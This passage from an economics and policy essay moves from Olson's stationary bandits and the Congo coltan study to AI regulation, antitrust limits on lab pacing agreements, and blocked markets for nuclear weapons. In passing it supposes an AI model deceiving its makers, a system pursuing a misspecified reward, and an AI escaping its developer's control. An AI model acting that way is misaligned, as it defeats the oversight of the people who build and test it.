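Unlike Nozick and Cowen, who both began with customers, the economist Mancur Olson began with thieves in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). In a land without order, roving bandits take whatever they find, and people stop producing things that bandits can take. Everyone can gain if one bandit defeats the others, settles down and steals regularly through taxes.

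Imagine a village that would harvest 100 if it could keep everything, and 1 less for every percentage point that it expects to lose. (The numbers are invented.)

| Share taken | Harvest | Ruler's income | Left for the villagers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 80% | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A roving bandit takes everything, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. The villagers stop planting, and soon there is nothing to take. A settled bandit takes half, because that brings him the most. The villagers would much prefer to give up only 20 per cent, but they are still better off than they were under the roving gangs.

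He also has a reason to protect trade. Suppose guarding the road to market costs him 5 and raises the harvest that people would grow without a tax from 100 to 140. At his 50 per cent tax, the actual harvest rises from 50 to 70 and his income from 25 to 35, so he gains 5 after paying the guards. A roving bandit would never pay for guards, since others would collect the benefit. But the settled bandit counts only his own half of any gain. If repairing a bridge cost 5 and added 8 to the harvest, he would get only 4 and leave the bridge broken.

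A ruler's incentive to leave property alone depends on how long he expects to stay in power. Suppose a farmer's ox is worth 20 and adds 2 a year to the ruler's taxes. A ruler who expects to last fifteen years will leave the ox alone and collect 30. One who expects to last five years would collect only 10 in taxes, so he takes the ox.

In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Cowen objected that Olson treats the settled bandit as a profit maximiser, and pointed to Stalin and Mao. A secure ruler who wants glory, revenge or a new kind of society may ruin the people he could have taxed.

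### The price of coltan

*On the Origins of the State* (Sánchez de la Sierra 2020) tested Olson's idea in eastern Congo, where the central government had lost control of large areas and armed groups ran territory of their own. Ten surveyors collected histories covering 1995 to 2013 for 239 villages and the 411 mining sites connected to them. They spent a week in each village, interviewing households privately and checking their accounts against those of local elders.

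The armed groups could look a lot like governments. One had 2,377 fighters and administrators in 2017 and taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages. It took a census, issued mining permits, punished theft and tax evasion, monopolised the sale of beer and cigarettes, and had its own anthem. It charged businesses a 10 per cent turnover tax, a rate meant to compete with the official Congolese one.

Two changes in world prices provided the experiment. In 2000, as Sony prepared to release the PlayStation 2, which used a metal ore called coltan, speculation pushed coltan's price from $90 to $590 a kilogram before it collapsed. The price of gold rose steeply after 2006 as investors looked for safety. Local gunmen caused neither change, since the coltan speculation took place abroad and Congo produces far too little gold to affect the world price.

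Miners carry coltan out in visible sacks of up to 75 kilograms, but a day's gold can weigh less than a gram, and miners sometimes swallow it to hide it. When the price of coltan rose, armed groups fought over the mines, and the share of coltan areas attacked jumped by 65 percentage points in 2000. The winners then tended to settle at the mines, tax the sacks on their way out and provide security. When the price of gold rose, armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families spent their earnings. They sold work permits, taxed food markets and built administrations to collect the revenue.

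Some villagers gained from being ruled by armed groups. Sánchez de la Sierra had no statistics on their welfare, so he measured it by how many cattle they bought, how many weddings they held and how many people moved in. To separate the effect of armed rule from the groups' choice of richer villages, he used a 2003 peace agreement that made many groups leave. Rule by a local or regional militia raised welfare by about 0.7 standard deviations, a large effect. Rule by groups with foreign or outside backing brought no clear benefit. Olson's model cannot explain this difference because it assumes that bandits care only about their income. Militias had closer ties to the people they taxed, and villagers were much more likely to regard village militias as legitimate.

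Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that after the Congolese army stopped rebels from taxing certain villages, the rebels came back to plunder them. This fits the story of the ox, because the rebels had left property alone while they could tax it and took it once they had no future there.

The Congo study relies on people's memories of events up to twenty years earlier, and the people it covers already had experience of a state. Some of the armed groups were fragments of armies, and the tax tokens of the group with the anthem resembled those of Belgium's colonial government. The study is strong evidence that valuable trade leads armed men to build something like a state, but it provides no evidence that traders would build one for themselves.

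Archaeologists and historians have mostly reached the same conclusion about the first states. The sociologist Charles Tilly compared European kings to racketeers who had to drive out rivals, protect their customers and collect enough money to do both. He observed that most attempts to build a state in Europe failed. Joram Mayshar, Omer Moav and Luigi Pascali, in *The Origin of the State* (2022), found that complex hierarchies grew up where cereals had a big advantage over roots such as cassava, not simply where the land was fertile. Grain ripens all at once and farmers have to store it, so a tax collector knows when to come and where to look. Cassava can stay in the ground until someone wants to eat it, which makes it harder to tax than grain, just as gold is harder to tax than coltan.

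So markets do seem to attract states, but by producing wealth that armed people can tax, not through the peaceful sale of protection. This weakens the view that markets and governments are separate tools that a society can adopt or drop as it chooses. A government that depends on taxes from an industry has a reason to protect it as well as to restrain it, even before the companies start lobbying.

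### What follows for AI

In May 2026 Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argued against leaving AI to the market. His Washington Examiner article, *Trusting the market on AI isn’t conservative. It’s dangerous* (2026), is a reply to libertarians who presume that any intervention will be worse than the problem. Thayer wrote that "markets depend on rules to remain sustainable", and that AI should be no exception to antitrust law, consumer protection and child safety rules.

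Smith and Hayek support Thayer on this point. Requiring safety tests for AI models is no more a departure from the free market than requiring party walls to stop fires from spreading. But the same argument would justify bad rules just as well as good ones. Many medieval guild rules, for example, existed to keep out competitors.

Thayer wants transparency, accountability and fair access, and he worries that a few companies control the best models and the computers needed to build them. Rules that opened the industry to more competitors would probably lower prices and spread power, but in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues they would also move resources from safety to speed. Antitrust law could even forbid the laboratories from agreeing to slow down. Hayek wanted a framework that made competition work as well as possible. That aim suits the market for bread, but it is wrong for an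 industry where competition itself is the danger.

Hayek's other test is more useful here. It requires a government to announce its rules in advance and apply them to everyone, so that people can plan around them. A law that barred the release of any model that failed a published test would meet Hayek's requirement. Letting an official decide, company by company, which models to approve would violate it, and would also make that official the obvious target for lobbyists. But nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a model will stay under control, so any early rules will have to leave something to an official's judgement.

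Rules also work best on things that are hard to hide. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city and is visible from space, while a stolen copy of a finished model fits on a few disks. A government can therefore control the computers that train a model far more easily than the finished model. For the same reason, bandits taxed sacks of coltan but not gold, which is easier to hide.

With no authority above them, the United States and China are like Nozick's agencies before any became dominant, and the dispute between Cowen and Caplan suggests which agreements they could keep. A promise to warn each other about an escaped AI system would largely enforce itself, because a country that hid an escape would also endanger itself. A joint slowdown would enforce itself only if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a country gains nothing by racing alone. If a lone racer would gain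 even a little, the slowdown becomes a cartel, and someone has to detect and punish cheating. A world body strong enough to do that to either country could also use its power for other purposes, as Cowen warned about the arbitrators.

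## Markets as one tool among institutions

Any institution strong enough to restrain a market has its own faults, so people who hold the tool view have to do more than point to the harm markets do. A society misapplies an institution by using it for a task that an available alternative would do better, even after accounting for the alternative's faults.

Suppose that selling AI models without a licence does 30 units of harm a year (the numbers are invented). A perfect regulator would prevent all of it without delaying any useful products. The regulator that the country could actually set up would cut the harm to 15, but it would cost 2 to run and delay useful products worth 10, for a total of 27. Since 27 is less than 30, the country would narrowly be misapplying the market by leaving sales unlicensed. If the delayed products were worth 20, the total would be 37, and the unlicensed market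 would be the right choice even though it does a lot of harm.

### Comparing real institutions with real ones

Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) for comparing markets, firms and governments, all of which cost something to run. He wrote that the best response to a harmful side effect is sometimes to do nothing, because every remedy would cost more than the harm. Harold Demsetz described what he called the "nirvana" approach in *Information and Efficiency* (1969). Someone taking this approach finds that a real market falls short of an ideal and concludes that the government should step in, without asking how a real government would do. Demsetz was criticizing Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that private firms do too little research because they can't capture all of its value.

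People who like markets make the same mistake when they compare slow and biased regulators with an imagined market whose customers can always spot a dangerous product.

Many institutions combine markets with state power. Economists used to cite the lighthouse as something only a government could supply, since a ship can use the light without paying. Coase found in *The Lighthouse in Economics* (1974) that private owners ran 22 of the 46 lighthouses in England and Wales in 1820 and charged ships a toll at the ports. They could supply this public good because royal patents made the tolls compulsory, and customs officers often collected them. A compulsory levy on AI developers that paid independent laboratories for safety research would work in much the same way.

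### Shared management

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, studied groups that manage a shared resource themselves. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described the Swiss village of Törbel, where a rule from 1517 forbids anyone to graze more cows on the common pasture in summer than they can feed through the winter. Another of her cases looks a lot like an AI race. Hundreds of cities and companies pumped groundwater from the West Basin, on the coast of Los Angeles, until seawater began to seep in. Any pumper who cut back alone would have given up water and done almost nothing to protect the basin.

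In 1945 a few of the pumpers sued the rest. While the case dragged on, they negotiated an agreement to cut back in proportion. It would take effect only when the owners of 80 per cent of the water rights had signed, so signing was safe because nobody had to cut back until nearly everyone else did. A "watermaster" then reported each year how much everyone had pumped, and the court made the cuts binding on those who refused to sign.

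AI laboratories could copy the conditional signature, and there are far fewer of them than there were pumpers. But the pumpers expected to need the basin for decades, while a laboratory may expect to win outright. It is also harder for outsiders to see what a company's computers are doing than to read a water meter. In the West Basin, the people who wrote the rules were the ones whose wells would have turned salty. If AI laboratories wrote the rules by themselves, they would choose the pace that suited them, so the outsiders who share the danger would need a say.

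### Work that a contract cannot describe

Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) when a government should do a job with its own employees and when it should pay a private contractor. If a contract could specify every detail of the job, the choice would hardly matter. In their main example, prisons, a contract can fix the number of guards but can't specify how a guard should handle every frightened or violent prisoner.

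In their model, a manager can look for cheaper ways to do the job, which lower its quality in ways the contract doesn't cover, or for better ways to do it. A contractor who finds a cheaper way uses it and keeps the savings. If he finds a better way, he has to bargain with the government for more money, and he gets half of the value. A government employee needs approval for both, and he gets a smaller share because the government could replace him and keep using most of his idea.

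Suppose a government wants somebody to test AI models before release and can use either a contractor or its own employee. Spending *e* million dollars on finding savings cuts the cost of testing by 12√*e* million, and spending *i* million on better tests makes them worth 8√*i* million more. The contractor keeps looking for savings until the last million he spends saves only one million, which happens at *e* = 36. He gets half the added value of better tests, so he stops spending on them at *i* = 4. The employee gets a quarter of any net gain, so he spends much less on both.

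| Millions of dollars | Savings | Damage to quality | Value of better tests | Manager's spending | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor, damage is ⅓ of savings | 72 | 24 | 16 | 40 | 24 |
| Employee, damage is ⅓ of savings | 12 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 14 |
| Contractor, damage is ⅔ of savings | 72 | 48 | 16 | 40 | 0 |
| Employee, damage is ⅔ of savings | 6 | 4 | 8 | 1.25 | 8.75 |

The contractor cuts costs too far in both cases, but he is still the better choice until the damage reaches about 52 cents for every dollar saved. If each dollar saved did two dollars of damage, he would still save 72 million, for a net loss of 96 million, while the employee would never get permission to make those cuts.

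A contract for AI testing can list the tests and the hours, but it can't make a tester follow up an odd result late on a Friday. If that result was the first sign of a model deceiving its makers, the damage could be thousands of times the savings, and this risk favours public testers. But the field is young and badly needs better methods, and the contractor in the example spends four times as much on them. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought the case for government employees was strongest where cost-cutting does great damage and innovation matters little. In AI safety, the potential damage and the need for innovation are both large, so it would make sense for private laboratories to invent the tests and for people who gain nothing from cutting corners to decide whether a model passes.

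Nonprofits could also do the testing. Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer showed in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001) that founders who can't take profits out as cash gain less by skimping on quality, which is a point in favour of evaluators such as METR.

The evidence on private prisons is mixed. Hart and his colleagues reported that they were about 10 per cent cheaper, mainly because they paid guards less. In 2016 the US Justice Department's inspector general found that, on most measures, federal contract prisons had more safety and security incidents per prisoner than comparable government prisons. But the contract prisons mostly held foreign citizens, so some of the difference may have come from differences between the prisoners.

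*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares writing a contract with designing a reward function, the score that an AI system learns to raise in training. Neither can include everything its designer wants, so a system that pursues the written goal may do things nobody wanted. A danger that officials overlook when writing a contract could easily be one that engineers also overlook when training the system.

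### The case for markets in AI

Hayek's best argument for markets is about knowledge. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he imagined that tin becomes scarce. Its price rises, and people all over the world use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin. Each knows what they could use instead, and no planner could collect all that knowledge. AI has even more possible uses than tin. A translator or a hospital clerk can find out in an afternoon whether a model helps, and can judge from the price whether it helps enough to justify the computing power it uses.

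Markets also allow many independent attempts. In 1982 the Japanese government started a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers, designed mainly for logical reasoning. Commercial AI eventually came from neural networks, which few people took seriously at the time. If each approach has a 20 per cent chance of working, a planner who backs only one will probably fail, while ten firms with independent approaches have an 89 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. This applies to safety methods as much as to products.

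But the same arithmetic applies to disasters. If each of ten firms has an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent. Having many firms try works very well when everyone can copy the successes and each failure hurts only the firm responsible. This is true of AI chatbots and medical software, but not of an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

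A third argument is that private firms limit the power of governments. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), Milton Friedman gave the example of Hollywood's blacklist of suspected communists. The blacklisted screenwriter Dalton Trumbo kept selling scripts under other names, and won an Oscar as "Robert Rich", because producers could make money from his work. Friedman thought Trumbo would have had no such way around the blacklist if the state had employed everyone. The film studios ran the blacklist themselves, which complicates the example, but they could not stop every producer from buying blacklisted writers' scripts. If the government had owned the only advanced AI, it would have had no competitors to get around its decisions, and Anthropic could not have refused the Pentagon's requests.

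Markets can also reward safety when companies compete for employees. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. His strategy is a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes its rivals copy it. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some recruits name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which speeds up everyone else.

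The most urgent argument for markets is that, as the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called letting people die by holding back AI a form of murder. Effective accelerationists, who want to develop technology as fast as possible, add that everything good comes from growth and that free markets are the best way to organise a technological society. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, reply that this means managing a 21st-century technology with an 18th-century system. That is a poor reply, because old institutions can still work.

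About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 per cent of humanity. Even if advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would be worth it, counting only people alive now, if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI prevented a tenth of deaths, 0.075 points would be enough. In Gan's main scenario, a common rule that delays arrival by at most a year cuts the chance of catastrophe by 28 points.

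Andreessen thinks the danger is close to zero, and if he is right, delay is a pure loss. But people who put the risk at 10 per cent and still oppose delay need to explain why a year of safety work wouldn't reduce it by even one point. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes a more careful case for speed. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, and finds that people alive today should often accept a high risk. Yet it favours moving fast only until the system is nearly ready, then pausing briefly before using it fully. These arguments for speed aren't specific to markets, since a government could also decide to hurry.

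### When competition law forbids slowing down

Competition law exists to keep markets working. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors from agreeing to fix prices or limit production. Courts treat the most blatant of these agreements as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. Whether the companies could legally agree to slow down together therefore depends a great deal on which standard a court would apply.

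Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's analysis, warns that a court could see a pacing agreement as a plain agreement to restrict output, in which case even a convincing safety argument would probably not save it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument from the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had defended its ban on competitive bidding by claiming that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was good or bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

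Holland & Knight expects a court to look much more kindly on companies that fund safety research together while each sets its own schedule. John Bergmayer of the consumer group Public Knowledge made a similar point in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. He thought the laboratories had created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down, when they could have presented common safety procedures that happened to delay some releases. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, saw little problem, arguing that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run.

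A 1980s law on joint research, since extended to standard-setting and joint production, guarantees that qualifying projects are judged under antitrust law's rule of reason, but Holland & Knight considers the protection only partial. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of a lawsuit can deter companies even if they would win. He says they might avoid joint testing, sharing incident reports, pooling computers and an agreed pause. Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on this in 2024. That year the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in force since 2000.

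On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. He wanted independent evaluators inside each company, which a company could arrange without its competitors' agreement. But he also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits, such as safety tests that a model must pass once it can break into computers on its own. He acknowledged that such an agreement might need government mediation or a waiver of antitrust law.

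Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reported an antitrust suit against the four companies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, four subscribers claimed that a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They agreed that AI needs to slow down, but objected to the companies deciding how in private. Altman said that the work need not wait for an exemption, so the law had not stopped everything.

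Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging", meaning building barriers against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the administration, also called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thought the companies already had more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggested.

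Most of the antitrust experts surveyed in November for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) agreed with him. They opposed an exemption but would welcome official guidance, such as letters in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One pointed to industries' long history of using safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. Another preferred that the government regulate AI directly, since the developers had already shown they lacked the incentive to be careful.

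A case involving European carmakers illustrates what these experts fear. Several of them worked together on technology to clean exhaust fumes, then agreed not to clean them any better than the law required. The European Commission fined them about a billion dollars. An agreement on AI safety tests could similarly hold back safety work if it became a reason for companies to do no more than pass the tests.

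Competition law is a much bigger obstacle to a slowdown that AI companies agree among themselves than to one required by law. When all the competitors think a race is dangerous, a ban on agreements to restrict output keeps the race going. An exemption would remove that obstacle, but it would also bring back the cartel that Cowen and Sutter described, with firms deciding in private who may join. A law that set the same limits for every laboratory would avoid both problems, because no company would need an agreement with a rival. American courts also allow competitors to lobby for such a law together.

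In his November essay, Amodei asks for legislation of this kind, with risk assessments before training, outside tests, and government power to block unsafe models. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his proposals also include a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build its successor. Anthropic had meanwhile delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, which no competition law forbids. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that his proposals had a chilly reception outside his company.

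### Who chooses the tool

Venkatesh doubts the tool view's assumption that somebody is free to choose the best institution. He argues that owners of capital tend to want less tax and regulation than the average voter, and that they have unusual means of getting their way. They can stop investing, they own much of the press, and they pay for lobbyists and election campaigns. He concedes that capitalist countries have banned child labour and restricted pollution when trade unions, voters or protest movements pushed hard enough. But he expects future people to lose because they can't apply any such pressure.

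Voters have more reason to push for AI safety than for the welfare of people in ten thousand years, because they could be among the victims. But they face well-funded opposition. In August 2025, investors at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored the state's AI safety bill. Such a campaign can deter other legislators even if its target wins, because they see that sponsoring a similar bill could make them targets too. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections. Meta had also spent more than $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025.

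The AI industry is divided over regulation, though. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Both campaigns depended on AI money, with some owners paying for the rules that others were paying to stop. This is a real difficulty for Venkatesh's argument, which treats owners as a class.

The lawyer and designer Matthew Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, expects the choice to get harder. He thinks we should worry less about AI that escapes control and more about AI that works as intended. He borrows an example from the political theorist Langdon Winner. The University of California developed a mechanical tomato harvester that worked properly, but only large farms could afford it. As a result, the number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and about 32,000 jobs were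 lost, though nobody had designed the machine to do that.

Butterick thinks AI will replace workers on a far larger scale, and that its owners will then keep the public content with cheap or free goods and services. A government can't stop someone's unemployment benefit because he criticised it, but a private company could withdraw its services for that reason. People who have lost their bargaining power as workers would depend on the companies they needed to restrain. He compares this with oil states, whose rulers can live on oil money and don't need their citizens' taxes or consent.

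Norway is an important exception in Butterick's comparison. It had a strong democracy before it found oil, put the money in a public fund and remained a democracy. He answers that the wealth still made its government less disciplined, which is a mild problem compared with Venezuela's. He also relies heavily on AI executives' predictions about jobs, and he has an interest in the matter because he is suing AI companies over their training data. Still, if he is even partly right, a society can't wait to see how things turn out before choosing which tool to use.

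Owners have sometimes lost political fights over regulation. Large technology companies wanted a ban on state AI laws, but the US Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove it from a budget bill. California and New York passed AI safety laws that year, and the European Union's AI Act survived years of lobbying. Carmakers lost a similar fight in 1970, when the Senate voted 73 to 0 to make them cut the main pollutants in exhaust by 90 per cent within about five years. They said it was impossible and won several delays, but they met most of the targets by the early 1980s.

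The AI industry did win weaker laws. California's first attempt, in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and to be able to shut down their models. The governor vetoed it after many AI companies and investors objected. The law that passed a year later mostly requires disclosure. New York's governor also had her state's bill softened before she signed it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, which gave the industry part of what the Senate had refused.

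That is a more moderate version of Venkatesh's prediction, in which rules do pass, but late and in a milder form. The delay can do great harm. American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s, and several of their workers soon died of lead poisoning, but the final ban on leaded petrol for cars did not take effect until 1996.

### Rules that suit the biggest companies

Other critics fear that AI companies will be regulated too much because the companies themselves will write the rules. Andreessen and his business partner, Ben Horowitz, have argued that large companies use regulation to keep start-ups out. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in 2025 of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and a year later called the request for an antitrust exemption a pretext for a cartel. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, writes from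 a different political direction. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so he doesn't want it to decide how fast AI development should go.

A safety law can burden start-ups more than large companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. Legislators can allow for this, as California did by applying its law's heaviest duties only to developers that train very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Horowitz's firm also has a stake in the outcome, because it invests in start-ups that would rather avoid the expense.

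The writer Cory Doctorow would instead respond to regulatory capture by breaking up dominant companies. He argues that capture happens when an industry has shrunk to a handful of companies, which can easily agree on what to lobby for and have monopoly profits to spend on lobbying. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top competition official also favors competition, as a way to reduce AI risk.

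Breaking up the AI laboratories would weaken their lobbyists, but in the race models more competitors mean more speed and less safety, so it would also make the race more dangerous. Keeping the number of laboratories small would slow the race but leave the regulator facing richer and better organised companies. A government that did this would need inspectors whom the industry neither pays directly nor hires afterwards.

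### Asking for a different economy

O'Neill and colleagues conclude that the economic system has to change. They argue that the alignment problem is also economic, because AI built in an economy that aims at endless growth is unlikely to serve human wellbeing. They want a "post-growth" economy, which would try to meet everyone's needs within environmental limits and stop treating a growing national income as the goal. AI systems would aim at "enough" on several measures without maximising any of them. Leading laboratories would become collectively owned nonprofits, or governments would run them jointly, as European countries run the physics laboratory CERN. Citing Ostrom, they also want to govern AI as a global commons.

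Some of these proposals don't need a new economy. A capitalist country could cap the computing power or electricity that goes into AI, and a private company could build systems that stop at "enough". The claim that today's economy would train AI "to pursue exponential growth as a goal" is doubtful, since developers train models to predict text, follow instructions and complete tasks. A growth-minded owner might give a system that goal later, but the goal would then come from how the system is used rather than how it was trained.

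Their main argument is also a clear case of what Demsetz complained about, because it compares the existing economy, with all its faults, to an alternative that has already achieved its aims. The first reason they give for AI being safer in a post-growth economy is that the economy would by then be aligned with human wellbeing. To stop the arms race between technology companies, they propose democratic ownership and nonprofit status. But OpenAI was a nonprofit when its leaders first talked about how to win, and the proposal would do nothing about a race between states unless the states agreed to it.

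Some suggest that advanced AI might make central planning practical because it could handle the calculations. Hayek's objection to central planning was only partly about calculation. Much of what a planner needs to know is never written down, and people often discover what they want only when they have to pay for it. A very capable AI might learn some of this by watching everyone closely, but that would give the planner the kind of power that defenders of markets fear.

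The objection about owners' influence is also a bigger problem for O'Neill and colleagues than for the tool view. If AI companies can stop a government from licensing their models, they can certainly stop it from turning the companies into nonprofits.

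## Keeping a good out of the market: nuclear weapons

A government can also take a single good out of the market and leave the rest of the economy as it is. Philosophers use the term "blocked exchange" for a sale that a society forbids even though the buyer and seller are both willing. Capitalist countries have always kept nuclear weapons out of private hands, so these weapons are a good test of whether such a block can last and how much danger it removes.

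### Reasons to forbid a willing sale

The political philosopher Michael Walzer argued in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) that money, political office, punishment, education and love are different kinds of goods, each with its own rule for who should get it. In his view, money does harm when it buys the other kinds, so that people who do well in trade also end up with the offices and the court verdicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Markets* (2013) quotes his line that "the morality of the bazaar belongs in the bazaar". According to *Spheres of Justice #6* (2019), a blog summary, his list of blocked sales includes slaves, votes, and exemptions from military service and jury duty.

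Walzer's theory explains well why nobody may buy a nuclear weapon, because the buyer would turn money into a state's power over other people's lives. The theory is less helpful on who should have such weapons. Walzer takes his answers from what a society already thinks a good is for, and a society may think nuclear weapons are for threatening its neighbours.

The philosopher Debra Satz looks at what a market does to people, whatever is being sold. In *Noxious Markets*, a draft chapter of her 2010 book, she describes four marks of a harmful market. *Satz' Account of Noxious Markets* (2013) treats them as rough guidelines, but a high score on one can be enough for a market to count as harmful.

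| Satz's mark | One of her examples | A market in nuclear warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme harm to buyers, sellers or outsiders | Diamond sales that pay for a civil war | Very high |
| Damage to people's standing as equals | Buying and selling votes | High, since an owner could threaten everyone else |
| Weak knowledge or agency | International arms sales, because many of the people affected take no part | Very high, since people in a target city have no say |
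| Extreme vulnerability of one side | A desperate person who accepts any price | Low, since most buyers and sellers would be rich |

Satz thinks the remedy for a harmful market should depend on what makes it harmful. Better information may help buyers who don't understand a deal, and redistributing income may help the desperate. Neither would make a market in nuclear warheads safe, so a ban is the only one of her remedies left.

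In *What Money Can't Buy*, Sandel (1998), a political philosopher at Harvard, gives two other reasons for blocking a sale. The first is coercion, since a peasant who sells a kidney to feed his family has not really agreed freely. The second is corruption, which means that selling some goods degrades them. The corruption objection would apply even if everyone were rich.

Selling warheads would be just as alarming if all buyers and sellers were equally wealthy and perfectly informed, so the coercion objection doesn't explain the alarm. Corruption doesn't explain it either. If money spoils friendship or surrogate motherhood, it does so by degrading something good in them, but selling a hydrogen bomb doesn't degrade the bomb. Satz argues in Boston Review's *The Egalitarian Intuition* that corruption gives little guidance on where to use markets, and the case of nuclear weapons supports her claim.

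Elizabeth Anderson's version is more useful. *A Mistake in the Commodification Debate* (Semrau 2017) explains her view that people can value some goods properly only under suitable social conditions, which market norms may erode. For Anderson, something is a commodity when market norms alone govern how people make, exchange and enjoy it, so paying for it is not enough to make it one. On this account, a government can pay a company to maintain warheads without treating them as commodities, provided that profit does not determine how many are made or who controls them.

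Semrau argues that both sides judge a market by its transactions, when they should compare the world with that market to the best available world without it. This is a version of Demsetz's objection to comparing real markets with ideal governments. Sandel likewise says that showing a sale is wrong does not settle whether to ban it.

The case for keeping warheads out of the market is fairly easy to make. Markets are very good at getting a product to everyone who will pay for it, usually at a falling price, and the risk of an explosion rises with the number of owners. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each owner has a 0.1 per cent chance of setting off a warhead in any year. With nine owners, the chance of at least one explosion in fifty years is about 36 per cent. With a hundred owners, it is over 99 per cent.

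### If nobody may have it, nobody may sell it

The philosophers Jason Brennan and Peter Jaworski (2016) argue in *If You May Do It for Free, You May Do It for Money* that a sale never makes an otherwise permissible act wrong, and they think critics blame markets for wrongs that have other sources. They agree that nuclear weapons should not be for sale, but only because they think no country should have them. Under their Principle of Wrongful Possession, if it is inherently wrong to possess something, it is normally wrong to buy or sell it, and they would consider giving a bomb away just as bad.

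They don't try to prove that no country may have nuclear weapons. They write that if peaceful countries such as England and France may have them, then those countries may sell them to each other, but not to Myanmar or to the average citizen.

This account closely fits the law for private citizens. American law makes it a crime to make, acquire, possess or transfer an atomic weapon outside the government's programme, whether or not money changes hands. The account fits the law between states less closely. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, so France may keep its warheads but may not sell one to Britain.

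That rule doesn't refute Brennan and Jaworski, because it forbids gifts as well as sales. But it limits transfers even between parties that may both lawfully have the weapons, and there are good reasons for this. Inspectors can check compliance more easily when a rule has no exceptions than when it has a list of approved customers, and a warhead is easier to steal in transit.

*The moral limits of what, exactly?* (Agmon, 2024) distinguishes alienation (transferring something at all), commodification (exchanging it for something else), marketization (trading it in a market, with competition and prices) and privatization (handing a public task to a private body). Brennan and Jaworski answer only objections to commodification. The treaty blocks alienation of warheads, so it doesn't matter whether anyone pays for them.

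Brennan and Jaworski also admit that a market can make an existing wrong worse, because "incentives incentivize", and that they would not want to industrialise murder. For nuclear weapons, this admission matters more than their main thesis. The wrong lies in possessing the weapons, but a market would increase the number of owners and pay people to find new buyers.

### How American law shut private owners out

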